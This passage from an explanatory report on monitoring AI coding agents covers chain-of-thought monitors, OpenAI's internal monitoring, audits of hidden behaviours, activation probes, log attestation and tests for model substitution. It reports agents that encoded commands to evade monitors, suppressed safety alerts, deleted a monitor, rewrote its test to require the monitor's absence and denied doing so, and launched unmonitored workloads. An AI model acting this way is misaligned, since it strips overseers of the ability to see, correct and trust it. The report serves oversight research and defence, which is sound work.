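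A model can take a person's sex into account without thinking about it at length, but stealing data from a well-protected server takes a plan. Bürger and colleagues expect chain-of-thought monitoring to work when a behaviour requires many consecutive steps of computation devoted mainly to it. If they are right, a bank couldn't rely on the chain of thought to find out whether its loan system discriminates by sex, but a security team might still use it to catch an agent planning a break-in.

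*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) sets a lower standard than a complete account of the model's reasoning, requiring only that the incriminating part appear in readable form whenever a harmful action depends on reasoning. Mowshowitz doubts that the need for reasoning guarantees even this. He suggests that a revolutionary whose notebook the secret police will read can still use it to write down train times, which help with the plot without revealing it.

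### How OpenAI monitors its own coding agents

OpenAI relies heavily on the chain of thought to monitor the agents its staff use. In March 2026, the company was using GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most capable model, to review 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The monitor received everything the agent had read and done, including its tool calls and chain of thought. Serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes.

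The monitor found agents that encoded commands to get past other monitors, called other copies of themselves to avoid restrictions, and tried to upload files to the public internet. Some tried to slip instructions into messages to the user. OpenAI had found no real case of sabotage, scheming or sandbagging at that point. This is only moderately reassuring, because an agent that sandbagged without writing about it would leave little for the monitor to find.

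A model that reviews another copy of itself may share its faults or even cooperate with it. OpenAI still thought its strongest model was the best monitor on balance, and it had other models, including older ones, review the same sessions.

#### What the coverage figure left out

The 99.9% figure covered coding traffic, and the system didn't cover the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in in July. METR and Redwood Research then each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports their estimate that the system could review only 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a model at least as strong. The March figure describes a different set of traffic, so the two percentages don't conflict.

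The researchers also found two settings that could turn monitoring off for new agents and a way for an agent to keep hundreds of its recent actions from the monitor. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers haven't verified the fixes, and only OpenAI has their full 61-page report.

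By September, OpenAI had extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, both inside the company and by customers. In October, it disclosed two cases that show how agents could still weaken this monitoring during ordinary work (Help Net Security, *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, 2026).

In one case, a researcher told an agent not to post anything in Slack. The agent first concluded that this didn't apply to automatic safety alerts, but later decided it did and had them suppressed. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no one received an alert. In the other case, an agent moving some software to a new setup removed the monitor and replaced the test that checked for it with one that required it to be absent. The agent denied removing the monitor when the user asked.

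OpenAI found several cases in which an agent that was still monitored had started new AI workloads that weren't. A monitor that sees an agent's complete chain of thought can therefore still miss what happens in the workloads that agent starts. OpenAI has updated the program that reviews its coding agents' actions so that it blocks attempts to disable monitoring, and plans to shut down workloads without evidence of adequate monitoring.

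### Does access to the model's insides help?

If a model's text can omit what influences it, inspecting the network is an obvious next step. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then had four teams with different levels of access look for it. Three teams found it, but four teams are too few to separate the value of better access from differences in skill. In another exercise that year, Taylor and colleagues found that black-box access wasn't enough to identify sandbagging models.

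In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so they could repeat the search thousands of times. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model, used whatever extra tools it had and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right.

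With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools were black-box methods that used a helper model to write many varied prompts:

| Method, with a helper model | How it works | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion | The target continues raw text outside the usual chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling | The target writes the next message from the user | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | The target has to begin its answer with words the investigator supplies | 51.6% |

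White-box tools helped less. They raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on the models that were easiest to investigate, but made the investigator slightly worse on models with the strongest training against confession. One tool altered the target's activations to make it more honest, but the target then often confessed to faults it didn't have. Overall success with that tool fell to 22.3%.

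Part of the problem was how the investigator used the evidence. One hidden behaviour was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. A tool that breaks activations into recognisable concepts pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable investigator might learn more from the same tool.

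These results are encouraging for a remote monitor, but the experiment's "black-box" methods included prefilling and text completion outside the chat format, which a chat service may not allow its customers to use. Without the helper model, those methods did no better than ordinary chat. None of the tools helped much with the hardest group of models, which the investigator identified only 22.2% of the time on average. Since the testers had trained in each behaviour separately, these models may also be easier to investigate than one that developed a hidden aim during its main training.

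#### When the model doesn't explain itself

White-box tools can also appear more useful than they are, because they may find behaviour that questioning the model would have revealed anyway. *Pando* (2026) tests for this using models that explain their decisions faithfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were faithful, questioning the model worked at least as well as every white-box method. When they were missing or misleading, some white-box methods added information, especially those that trace which parts of the input affected the answer.

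*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that the more often a model mentioned its hidden bias, the more often a black-box investigation succeeded, with a correlation of 0.79. A monitor therefore loses more from having no internal access when the model is less open about its behaviour. A monitor that has only text may not know how open the model is.

### Sending the activations, or only a score

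OpenAI is looking at activations as a possible alternative to the chain of thought. A monitor on another machine could in theory receive all of them, but the amount of data is enormous. Take a model with 80 layers, each of which produces 8,192 numbers for every token, at two bytes per number:

80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes, or about 1.3 megabytes per token.

A token takes up only a few bytes as text. If the model writes 50 tokens a second, one session produces about 65 megabytes of activations a second, which would use half the capacity of a one-gigabit network connection. The model also computes activations for the text it reads, and a coding agent may read far more than it writes. Sending only one layer would take 16 kilobytes per token, which is manageable for a few sessions but still thousands of times more than the text.

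The usual solution is to process the activations on the machine that produces them, using an *activation probe*. The simplest probe multiplies each of the 8,192 numbers from one layer by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Its designers set the weights by training it on examples labelled as, say, harmful or harmless. At two bytes per score, the host then sends 100 bytes a second instead of 65 million.

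Probes also need very little computing power, because the model has already produced the activations. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that probes did about as well as medium-sized language models at recognising conversations in which a mistake could seriously harm the user. In preliminary tests, *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) found that probes were better than three commercial language models at judging whether prompts were harmful, though all three models are now old. Neither result shows that activations contain warnings missing from the text. The first paper leaves that question open and recommends probes mainly as a first filter that passes suspicious conversations to a monitor that uses more computing power.

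A probe that scores well in testing may not do as well in real use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes trained on short texts failed on long ones. This is a serious weakness for monitoring coding agents, whose sessions can be very long. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) warns that even a probe that separates two sets of examples almost perfectly may have learned some difference between them other than malicious content.

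A monitor's accuracy also depends on how many high scores trigger an alarm. Suppose a probe wrongly gives a high score to 1 in 100,000 harmless tokens, and the monitor raises an alarm after any high score. A harmless session of 10,000 tokens then has almost a 10% chance of causing a false alarm. As with missed heartbeats, waiting for several high scores would reduce false alarms, but the monitor could then miss a brief warning.

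A probe also measures only what its designers chose in advance. If a new kind of misuse is discovered later, a security team can search its old text logs for it, but old probe scores for a different danger will be of little use.

The largest drawback of a probe is that it puts part of the monitor back on the monitored machine. When the model runs on its developer's servers, a customer's agent normally can't reach the probe, but the customer has to trust the developer to run it and report the scores. When an open-weight model runs on the company's own server, an agent with administrator rights could replace the probe with a program that always sends low scores. The monitor would then need some proof that the right probe had run unaltered, which the next section discusses. If the probe's scores decide which conversations go to a second monitor that uses more compute, a false low score would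 also keep a conversation from reaching that monitor. Sending the second monitor a random sample of full conversations, whatever their scores, would give it some chance of detecting the false scores.

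## How can a remote monitor know that its data are true and complete?

When a remote monitor receives a low score from an activation probe, the session may have been harmless, or someone may have replaced the probe. The same doubt applies to every log or metric that a host sends. It breaks down into four questions, each of which needs different tools.

| Question | Tools that help | What they leave open |
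|---|---|---|
| Did the report come from the right machine? | Digital signatures; remote attestation | Whether the report is accurate |
| Has anyone altered it? | Digital signatures; hash chains | Changes made before the host signed or hashed the report |
| Is anything missing? | Sequence numbers; another party's records | Events that nobody recorded |
| Did the events happen as the report describes them? | Attestation of the recording software; another party's records; repeating the work | Events that left no other trace and that nobody can repeat |

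A report can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, the false tool outputs in the Hugging Face transcripts came from the right system and, by OpenAI's account, from unaltered logs.

### Signatures and hash chains

A digital signature helps the monitor check where a report came from and whether it has been altered. The host signs each report with a secret key, and the monitor checks the signature with a matching public key. If even one character has changed on the way, the check fails. *Signed Syslog Messages* (Kelsey, Callas and Clemm, 2010) specifies such a scheme for syslog, a common format for system logs. The scheme also lets the receiver put messages in order, notice missing ones and reject old ones that someone has resent.

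A signature proves only that the signer could use the key, so an intruder who controls the host may be able to sign false reports with the host's own key.

A *hash chain* protects entries that are already in a log. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, as in this example with short, invented hashes:

| Entry | Event | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
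| 1 | 10:00, agent starts a task | None | 4c1e |
| 2 | 10:02, agent reads `customers.csv` | 4c1e | 9b07 |
| 3 | 10:03, agent uploads 40 megabytes | 9b07 | e52d |

If someone later changes the file name in entry 2 to `README.md`, the hash of that entry becomes, say, 31fa. Entry 3 still contains 9b07, so anyone who recalculates the hashes will find the mismatch. Someone who controls the whole log could update entry 3 as well, but that would change entry 3's own hash from e52d. The monitor can detect this change if it already has e52d, so the host should send its latest hash to the monitor often, perhaps every minute.

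If the agent program never logs that the agent read `customers.csv`, the upload becomes entry 2, it contains the hash 4c1e, and all the hashes match. A hash chain protects only the entries in the log, so it can't reveal that an event was never logged.

### Finding what is missing

Sequence numbers reveal only the loss of records that already have a number, so the host should number events as early as possible. If the kernel numbers each event as it happens and a separate program sends the records out, the monitor will detect a gap when that program is overloaded and drops some. If the sending program assigns the numbers instead, any events it drops before numbering them leave no gap.

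Missing records are harder to notice at the end of a log than in the middle, because a log that stops at record 500 looks complete. The host can therefore include the number of its latest record in each heartbeat. If a heartbeat contains the number 520 and the monitor has only 500 records, 20 are late or lost.

To find events that the host never recorded, the monitor needs records from another source. For example, a company's own logs might show that its coding agents used 36 million tokens in a month, while the model's developer billed it for 40 million. A tenth of the billed usage is missing from the logs. An engineer may have started an agent on a machine without a collector. The cause could also be harmless. If an agent program repeats a request after a network error, it might log the request once while the developer counts it twice.

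This comparison would miss an agent that uses an engineer's personal account, because neither set of records includes that account. It also can't help with events that involve no other party, such as reading a local file. The two sets of records have to be under separate control, because two collectors on the same host would agree if an intruder had altered both.

OpenAI now does some of this matching for its own agents. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes four automated layers of monitoring, which use more computing power as a case gets more serious. For sensitive workloads, the last layer compares an agent's transcript with network logs and other telemetry before deciding whether to alert a person. A false tool output in the transcript would conflict with the network log if the real command had contacted another machine.

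#### Coverage

A monitor's data are incomplete if its logs cover only some of the AI systems in use, even if those logs are perfect. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found gaps of this kind in an exercise at OpenAI. But by November the company was monitoring all internal deployments that use tools, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

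Measuring coverage requires a count of everything that should be monitored. If a security team counts only the agents on its monitor's list, its coverage will always be 100%. A total from another source, such as the developer's bill, gives a more meaningful percentage.

Some monitored traffic also gets closer review than the rest. In OpenAI's system, activation probes screen the traffic, and a language model then reviews what they flag. OpenAI is still testing whether probes can detect new kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the language model a random 5% of the traffic that the probes didn't flag. If sessions are the unit of sampling, a bad session that the probes miss has a 5% chance of review. If the probes miss the same problem in 20 sessions, the chance that at least one is reviewed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

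A random sample also gives an estimate of what the probes miss. If the sample turned up three real problems, there would probably be about 60 in all the unflagged traffic. The estimate will be too low if the language model also misses some of the problems.

The extended system has caught at least one real incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September it flagged a model that had reached the internet during training. The alert came within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. This is good evidence that the system can work quickly, but it doesn't show how many incidents the system misses.

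### Remote attestation

A signed log doesn't prove that the right program wrote it. *Remote attestation* gives the monitor evidence about which software a distant machine has loaded. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), an informational document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, defines three main roles. The *attester* produces evidence about itself, the *verifier* judges that evidence, and the *relying party* uses the verdict to make a decision.

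In the running example, the attester is the company's server, where the coding agent runs. The verifier is a program on the security team's machine. The relying party could be the customer database, which has to decide whether to let the agent in. A typical exchange goes like this:

1. **Preparation.** The hardware manufacturer puts a secret signing key in the server and vouches for the matching public key. The security team stores the hashes of the software it has approved, called *reference values*.
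2. **Measurement.** When the server starts, code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system, before running it. The bootloader then hashes the kernel, and the kernel can hash the agent program and the collector.
3. **Challenge.** The verifier sends the server a random number that it has never used before.
4. **Evidence.** The server's hardware signs the hashes together with the random number and sends them back.
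5. **Appraisal.** The verifier checks the signature and the random number, and compares the hashes with the reference values.
6. **Decision.** The verifier sends its verdict to the database, which grants or refuses access.

Each layer measures the next one before starting it, so normally no layer has to measure itself. The exception is the code in read-only memory, for which the verifier relies on the manufacturer's assurance.

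The random number prevents *replay*, in which the server saves a good answer on Monday and sends it again on Thursday, after someone has changed the agent program. The verifier would reject the saved answer because it contains Monday's number.

Attestation can also strengthen a watchdog. Birkholz and colleagues describe one in a protected chip that restarts a device unless it regularly receives fresh attestation results about the device's health.

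#### What a valid attestation establishes

A valid attestation shows that a machine with a certain key loaded software with certain hashes. The random number shows that the signature is new, but the hashes may date from the last time the server started, which could be weeks ago. If a program changes in memory after it starts, its recorded hash stays the same until something measures it again.

The measurements also have to include the agent program's settings, because a hash of the program alone doesn't show whether its telemetry is on. Every new version of the program has a new hash, so the verifier will reject healthy servers unless the security team updates the verifier's reference values in time.

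Even a complete set of hashes doesn't show how the software will behave. Hashing a model's weights can show that the model on a server is the one the developer tested, which makes the test results relevant, but the model will still have any faults the tests missed. The Pentagon could in principle use attestation to confirm that the Claude Gov model on its network is the one Anthropic delivered, but a hash can't show what Anthropic trained into the model before delivery. Similarly, an approved agent's hashes still match when it follows malicious instructions from a web page.

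An attestation also covers only the machines that take part in it. Birkholz and colleagues describe *composite devices*, in which a lead attester collects evidence from other parts and passes it to the verifier. Their example is a large network router with several slots, only one of which can communicate with the verifier. A cluster of AI servers could work the same way. But if 100 servers attest correctly, their attestations still don't show whether there is a 101st. An inspector would have to find that server by other means, such as hashing the data centre's network traffic, which a later section covers.

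### Protected environments on AI chips

With the procedure above, the verifier has to trust every layer from the read-only memory to the operating system. A *trusted execution environment* reduces the number of layers. This is a protected area of a processor that is meant to prevent the rest of the machine, including its operating system and administrator, from reading or altering what is inside. The hardware can attest to the software inside.

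Attestation partly solves the problem of the replaced probe. If a company runs an open-weight model and its probe in a protected environment, an agent with administrator rights can't swap the probe for another program without changing the attested hashes. But the protection has to include the AI chips that compute the activations. If it covers only the server's main processor, the genuine probe might receive false activations, which would make its score meaningless.

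*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that trusted execution environments are widely available on ordinary processors, only now emerging on graphics processors (the most common AI chips), and inconsistently supported on other types of AI chip. Nvidia has offered one on its data-centre chips since the H100 generation. But a large model runs on many chips at once, often in several machines, so a monitor would need evidence about all of the chips and the connections between them.

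Memory is another limit. The protected environment in Jin and colleagues' experiments, on an Intel processor, could hold at most 16 gigabytes. A model with 14 billion parameters needs 28 gigabytes for its weights alone, at two bytes each. The researchers trained a small image model entirely inside the environment, but it took 210.7 seconds instead of 6.8. Most of that slowdown probably comes from using an ordinary processor instead of an AI chip, so it is a poor guide to how much protection would slow an AI chip.

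Researchers have also demonstrated physical attacks on such hardware, and Intel and AMD have replied that their products aren't designed to resist someone with physical access to the machine. This limit matters little when a company wants to protect a monitor from an agent on its own server, but much more when the operator itself isn't trusted, because the operator has the machine in its own building.

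### Repeating part of the work

AFTUNE, a system from Jin and colleagues, runs the model on ordinary AI chips and uses a protected environment only to recheck small parts of the work later. It is for clients who pay a provider to run a model, or to *fine-tune* it (train it further on the client's data), but aren't allowed to have the weights. Such a client can't easily tell whether the provider has used a cheaper model or skipped part of the training.

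A language model computes in layers, and the output of each layer is the input of the next. AFTUNE groups the layers into blocks. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in the experiments, has 32 layers, which make eight blocks of four. To check one of its answers:

1. The provider publishes a hash of the model's weights in advance.
2. While the model answers, the provider saves the activations at the boundaries between blocks and sends their hashes to the client.
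3. The client later chooses a block to check.
4. A protected environment on the provider's side loads the weights of that block and the saved activations, and confirms that they match the hashes.
5. It runs the four layers again and compares the result with the saved output.
6. It tells the client whether the block passed, and the weights remain secret.

The provider calculates the hashes itself, but they are still useful as evidence because each block constrains its neighbours. The saved output of one block has to be the saved input of the next, the first input is the client's own text, and the weights have to match the published hash. The provider also has to send all the hashes before it learns which block the client will check. For fine-tuning, Jin and colleagues recommend that clients wait until training has finished before checking anything, so that early checks don't reveal how they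 choose what to check.

#### Allowing for rounding

Different processors round numbers differently, so even an honest repetition rarely gives exactly the same result. AFTUNE therefore accepts small differences. If *y* is the saved output and *ŷ* the recalculated one, it computes the relative error

‖*ŷ* − *y*‖ / ‖*y*‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a list of numbers treated as a vector. Take a saved output of (3, 4) and a recalculated one of (3.003, 4.004). The difference has length 0.005 and the saved output has length 5, so the relative error is 0.001, or 0.1%. The block fails if the error is above a set threshold.

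The right threshold depends on how precisely the model stores its numbers. Many models use bfloat16, which takes two bytes per number. When Jin and colleagues checked answers in this format, ordinary rounding errors were often about as large as the smallest deliberate changes that could alter the answer, so no threshold could reliably separate the two. With float32, which takes four bytes, rounding errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, so the two were clearly separate. They recommend float32 as the minimum for checking answers. Bfloat16 was precise enough for checking fine-tuning, because harmful changes to the weights were much larger than the rounding errors.

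#### What it costs

These are the measured costs with blocks of four layers and, for fine-tuning, eight training steps:

| Work | Time without AFTUNE | Time with AFTUNE | Data to store | Time for one check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 2,048 examples | 62.8 seconds | 76.1 seconds (+21%) | 146.2 gigabytes | 48.2 seconds |
| Fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on 2,048 examples | 114.9 seconds | 134.9 seconds (+17%) | 206.4 gigabytes | 77.5 seconds |
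| One request to Llama-3.1-8B | 0.341 seconds | 0.355 seconds (+4%) | 0.84 megabytes | 12.5 seconds |
| One request to Qwen3-14B | 0.339 seconds | 0.363 seconds (+7%) | 0.88 megabytes | 27.0 seconds |

AFTUNE adds little delay to a single request, but its overhead could be higher for a coding agent. The requests in the experiment took about a third of a second, and AFTUNE has to save activations for every token, so the long texts that coding agents process would need much more storage. The experiments also used bfloat16 by default, so unless the request timings were an exception, they don't include the overhead of the more precise format that Jin and colleagues recommend.

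Checking takes far longer than recording. The Llama fine-tuning run lasted 76 seconds, but it has at least 128 blocks, and checking them one after another would take about 1.7 hours. Several protected environments could share the work, or the client could check only a sample of the blocks.

The chance that a sample reveals tampering depends on how many blocks the tampering affects. In an example from the paper, a provider has tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks and the client checks 10 at random. Each check has about a 90% chance of landing on an untouched block, so the client has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of detecting the tampering. If the provider had tampered with only one block, the chance would be 1%.

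For Llama, a client who checked 5% of the blocks would have an 87% chance of catching a provider that skipped a quarter of the training steps. The client would detect a change to 10% of the model's parameters at a single step only half the time, even after checking half the blocks.

A client who knows what to look for can detect more while checking fewer blocks. Suppose someone has replaced 10% of the training examples with malicious ones. Checking a random 20% of all the blocks would detect this 36% of the time, but checking 10% of the blocks that receive the training examples would detect it 98% of the time.

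The main alternative is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets a provider prove mathematically, without revealing the model's weights, that it did a computation correctly. It needs no protected hardware but is extremely slow. Jin and colleagues cite a system that took up to 15 minutes to produce the proof for a single token from a model with 13 billion parameters.

#### What a passed check establishes

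If every block of an answer passes, the client has strong evidence that the provider used the declared weights and computed the answer correctly. Attestation alone is weaker evidence, because it identifies the software but doesn't test the result. AFTUNE still depends on attestation for the protected environment that runs the checks, and a flaw in that hardware would undermine all of them. Jin and colleagues tested AFTUNE on language models of up to 14 billion parameters, so its overhead on the largest models is unknown.

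The method also works only for computations that someone can repeat. It could confirm that a model asked to run `cat README.md`, but it couldn't reproduce what the command did on the company's server. It covers only requests for which hashes exist. The client who sent a request will notice if its hashes are missing, but an outside inspector may not know the request was made.

AFTUNE also requires the provider to agree to store the activations and run the protected environment. Without that cooperation, a client may have to try to identify the model from its answers, as the next section discusses.

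## Can an outsider tell which model is answering?

Suppose the company in the running example moves its coding agent to an open-weight model and pays a hosting firm to run it. Every reply comes labelled with the model's name, but the firm could put that label on the output of any model. AFTUNE would need the firm's cooperation. Without that cooperation, the company has only black-box access, so it has to judge the model by its answers.

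A provider may answer requests with a different model from the one the customer chose. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) call this *model substitution* in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* The provider can save money by running a smaller model, or a *quantised* version of the chosen one, which stores each weight in fewer bits and so needs less memory. It might also send requests to another model when the chosen one is busy. Some changes are mistakes, like the faults at Anthropic in August 2025. After any of these changes, earlier test results may no longer apply to the model that is answering.

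### Setting it up as a statistical test

A language model usually picks each token partly at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always takes the most probable token. Above zero, the same model can answer a question differently each time. Different models can also give the same answer, so a single reply is weak evidence of which model is answering.

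An auditor compares many replies from the service with many from a reference copy of the model, which the auditor runs or has another reason to trust. The *null hypothesis* is that both sets come from the same distribution, meaning that each possible answer is as probable from one source as from the other. The test raises an alarm if the two sets differ by more than chance would plausibly produce. Its *power* is the probability of an alarm when the models differ.

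Suppose the reference copy answers "blue" 50% of the time when asked to name a colour, while a cheaper model does so 30% of the time. The auditor asks the service 100 times and raises an alarm if it answers "blue" 41 times or fewer. An honest service would trigger this alarm about 4% of the time. With 1,000 requests, a limit of 473 gives a similar false-alarm rate.

| Share of requests sent to the cheaper model | Expected share of "blue" | Chance of an alarm, 100 requests | Chance of an alarm, 1,000 requests |
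|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 4% | 5% |
| 10% | 48% | 10% | 34% |
| 20% | 46% | 18% | 80% |
| All | 30% | Over 99% | Almost 100% |

Full substitution is easy to detect here, but a provider that replaces only a tenth of the answers would probably pass even a test of 1,000 requests. Asking the same question 1,000 times would also be easy to notice, so practical tests use many different prompts.

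### Asking the model's name and testing its abilities

The easiest method is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues put such questions to four open-weight models and their quantised versions, 500 times each. The answers identified at most the model family and the developer. Questions about size or quantisation got a reliable answer less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA", which a provider can add, made the models much less likely to identify themselves correctly.

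Benchmark scores reveal large differences between models. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested unofficial resellers of closed models. What the resellers sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 37% on a medical exam, against 83.82% through Google's own service. Quantisation changes scores much less. In Cai and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% on a broad knowledge exam and its 8-bit version scored 77.84%. A provider could explain away a gap that small by pointing to an undisclosed temperature setting. It could also recognise well-known exam questions and send only those to the real model.

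Another option is to train a classifier to recognise each model's writing style. Earlier work reported about 98% accuracy at telling different models apart. But when Cai and colleagues trained classifiers on 10,000 texts from each version of a model, the classifiers distinguished the original from the quantised version with only about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing.

### Comparing samples of text

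Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced a test that compares whole answers, using a measure called *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). It starts from a simple score for how similar two answers are, such as the number of positions at which they have the same token. The discrepancy is then

average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the service's set − 2 × average similarity between the sets.

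Suppose answers from the same source match at 12 of 50 positions on average. If answers from different sources also match at 12, the discrepancy is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If they match at only 9, it is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To check whether 6 is more than chance would produce, the auditor shuffles all the answers into two random groups and recalculates the discrepancy, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 6 or more, the service fails the test.

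With 25 prompts and 10 answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models (an *endpoint* is one model as offered by one provider). Each audit cost $1 or less. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, while those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI.

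A failed test doesn't show what caused the difference, and the cause can be trivial. In a later audit, one provider's software left out the space at the start of each answer. This shifted every character by one position, and the MMD test flagged the service every time. After the auditors put the space back, the test flagged the service in about 21% of trials.

The test also loses power quickly when substitution is partial. Cai and colleagues found that when 20% of the answers came from an 8-bit version, the test did no better than chance. On smaller models, its power stayed below 20% even when every answer came from the quantised version.

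For identifying the model behind an agent, the choice of tool may matter more than the wording of a reply. *AgentProv* (2026) applies maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to those choices, counting two responses as similar only if the model chose the same option on the same kind of task.

### Ranking each answer

MMD needs several answers to each prompt, and a provider might notice the repetition. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid this by sending each prompt to the service only once. Their test has four steps:

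1. The auditor sends the service 100 ordinary prompts, taken from real conversations.
2. A local reference copy answers each prompt 100 times.
3. The reference copy scores all the answers by how far down its own list of likely next tokens each chosen token was.
4. The auditor works out where the service's answer ranks among the 100 reference answers to the same prompt. If it scores higher than 37 of them, its rank is 0.37.

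If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about 10 of the 100 in each tenth of the range. If 25 fall in the top tenth, the service is probably running something else. The test measures the unevenness by putting the *n* ranks in order, from *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, and computing

ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ ((2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*ᵢ)².

The term (2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) is where the *i*-th rank would be if the ranks were evenly spaced, so a large ω² means they are bunched together.

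Zhu and colleagues compared the two tests using 100 requests for each. The table gives each test's power, averaged over shares of substituted answers from 0 to 100%. A test that raised alarms at random 5% of the time would score 5%.

| Quantised substitute | Rank-based test | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 39% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 64% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 59% | 50% |
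| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 5% | 4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 13% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 5% | 9% |

Neither test detects 8-bit versions well. The rank-based test was far better at detecting hidden instructions that remove a model's safety limits, with an average power of at least 85%. But it requires a local copy of the model, so it can't be used on closed models, and Zhu and colleagues didn't try it against a provider that knows how the test works.

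### Comparing log-probabilities

Before a model picks a token, it calculates a probability for every token it could pick. Some services return the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities, called *log-probabilities*. In the colour example, suppose the substitute answers "blue" 47% of the time instead of 50%. An auditor who only counts answers would need about 1,700 requests for an 80% chance of noticing the substitution. With log-probabilities, one request could show the difference.

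The comparison is inexact because log-probabilities vary slightly with the hardware, the software and the other requests a server is handling. Cai and colleagues still conclude that log-probabilities are the strongest signal available to any software method. They base this on comparisons across different set-ups and don't give a detection rate, but later measurements support their conclusion. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) made 290 slightly altered versions of five small models and tried to tell them from the originals. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, log-probabilities scored 0.92, a set of 100 algebra questions 0.88 and MMD 0.67.

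But many services don't return log-probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues got them from only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers.

#### Why a determined provider can still cheat

Cai and colleagues' main finding is that no software method works reliably against a provider determined to avoid detection. The provider can stop returning log-probabilities, use the substitute model for so few answers that the test is unlikely to detect the switch, or recognise test queries and send them to the real model. They see more promise in hardware that proves which model is loaded, which the previous section covered.

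A stricter check is to rerun a particular answer. *DiFR* (2025) points out that MMD and the rank-based test check only whether answers fit the reference model's distribution, and don't use the random seed that produced them. Replaying recorded work, which the next section discusses, needs the provider's help.

### Allowing for honest differences

Honest providers run the same model with different temperatures, repetition penalties or standing instructions, often without documenting them. A test that compares a service with a single reference set-up can wrongly flag these differences as signs that the provider has substituted another model.

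In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) recalibrated MMD and the rank-based test to tolerate 16 to 18 legitimate set-ups. With 200 requests, neither test ever detected a provider that replaced 10% of its answers. Mei and colleagues adapted these tests themselves and were promoting a rival test, but the result fits the basic problem that the more variation a test tolerates, the less it can detect.

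Their own test looks for individual answers that are out of place. For each answer, it computes

*z* = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation,

where a token's surprise is higher the less probable the claimed model considered it. If the model expects a total surprise of 40 with a standard deviation of 5, and an answer has 58, then *z* is 3.6. The test first finds the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch are centred on zero, which removes most of the effect of a provider's settings. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. For short answers from the model Qwen3.8-27B, the service fails if there are more than 7 of these in 200.

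The test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of the 26 endpoints that appeared to serve the advertised model. When a tenth of the answers came from a substitute model, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and setting. An audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took up to eight minutes on one graphics processor.

The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. On short answers, the test detected it 33% of the time with 200 requests and 62% with 400. On longer answers, the detection rate reached 69% and 93% when one provider served the older model, but never exceeded 7% when the answers came from the developer's own platform, even with a quarter of them replaced.

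This is a clear improvement on the 2025 methods for catching partial substitution by a different model. It is much less useful for catching quantisation, because Mei and colleagues treat some 8-bit and 4-bit versions as legitimate. A customer who paid for full precision would need another test. The experiments also assume that the provider replaces answers at random. A provider that recognised the auditor's account could serve it honestly and cheat everyone else, so Cai and colleagues' main finding still holds.

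### When there is no reference copy

Nobody outside the developer can run a reference copy of a closed model such as Claude or GPT-6 Astra. But a customer who buys access through a reseller can use the developer's own service as the reference.

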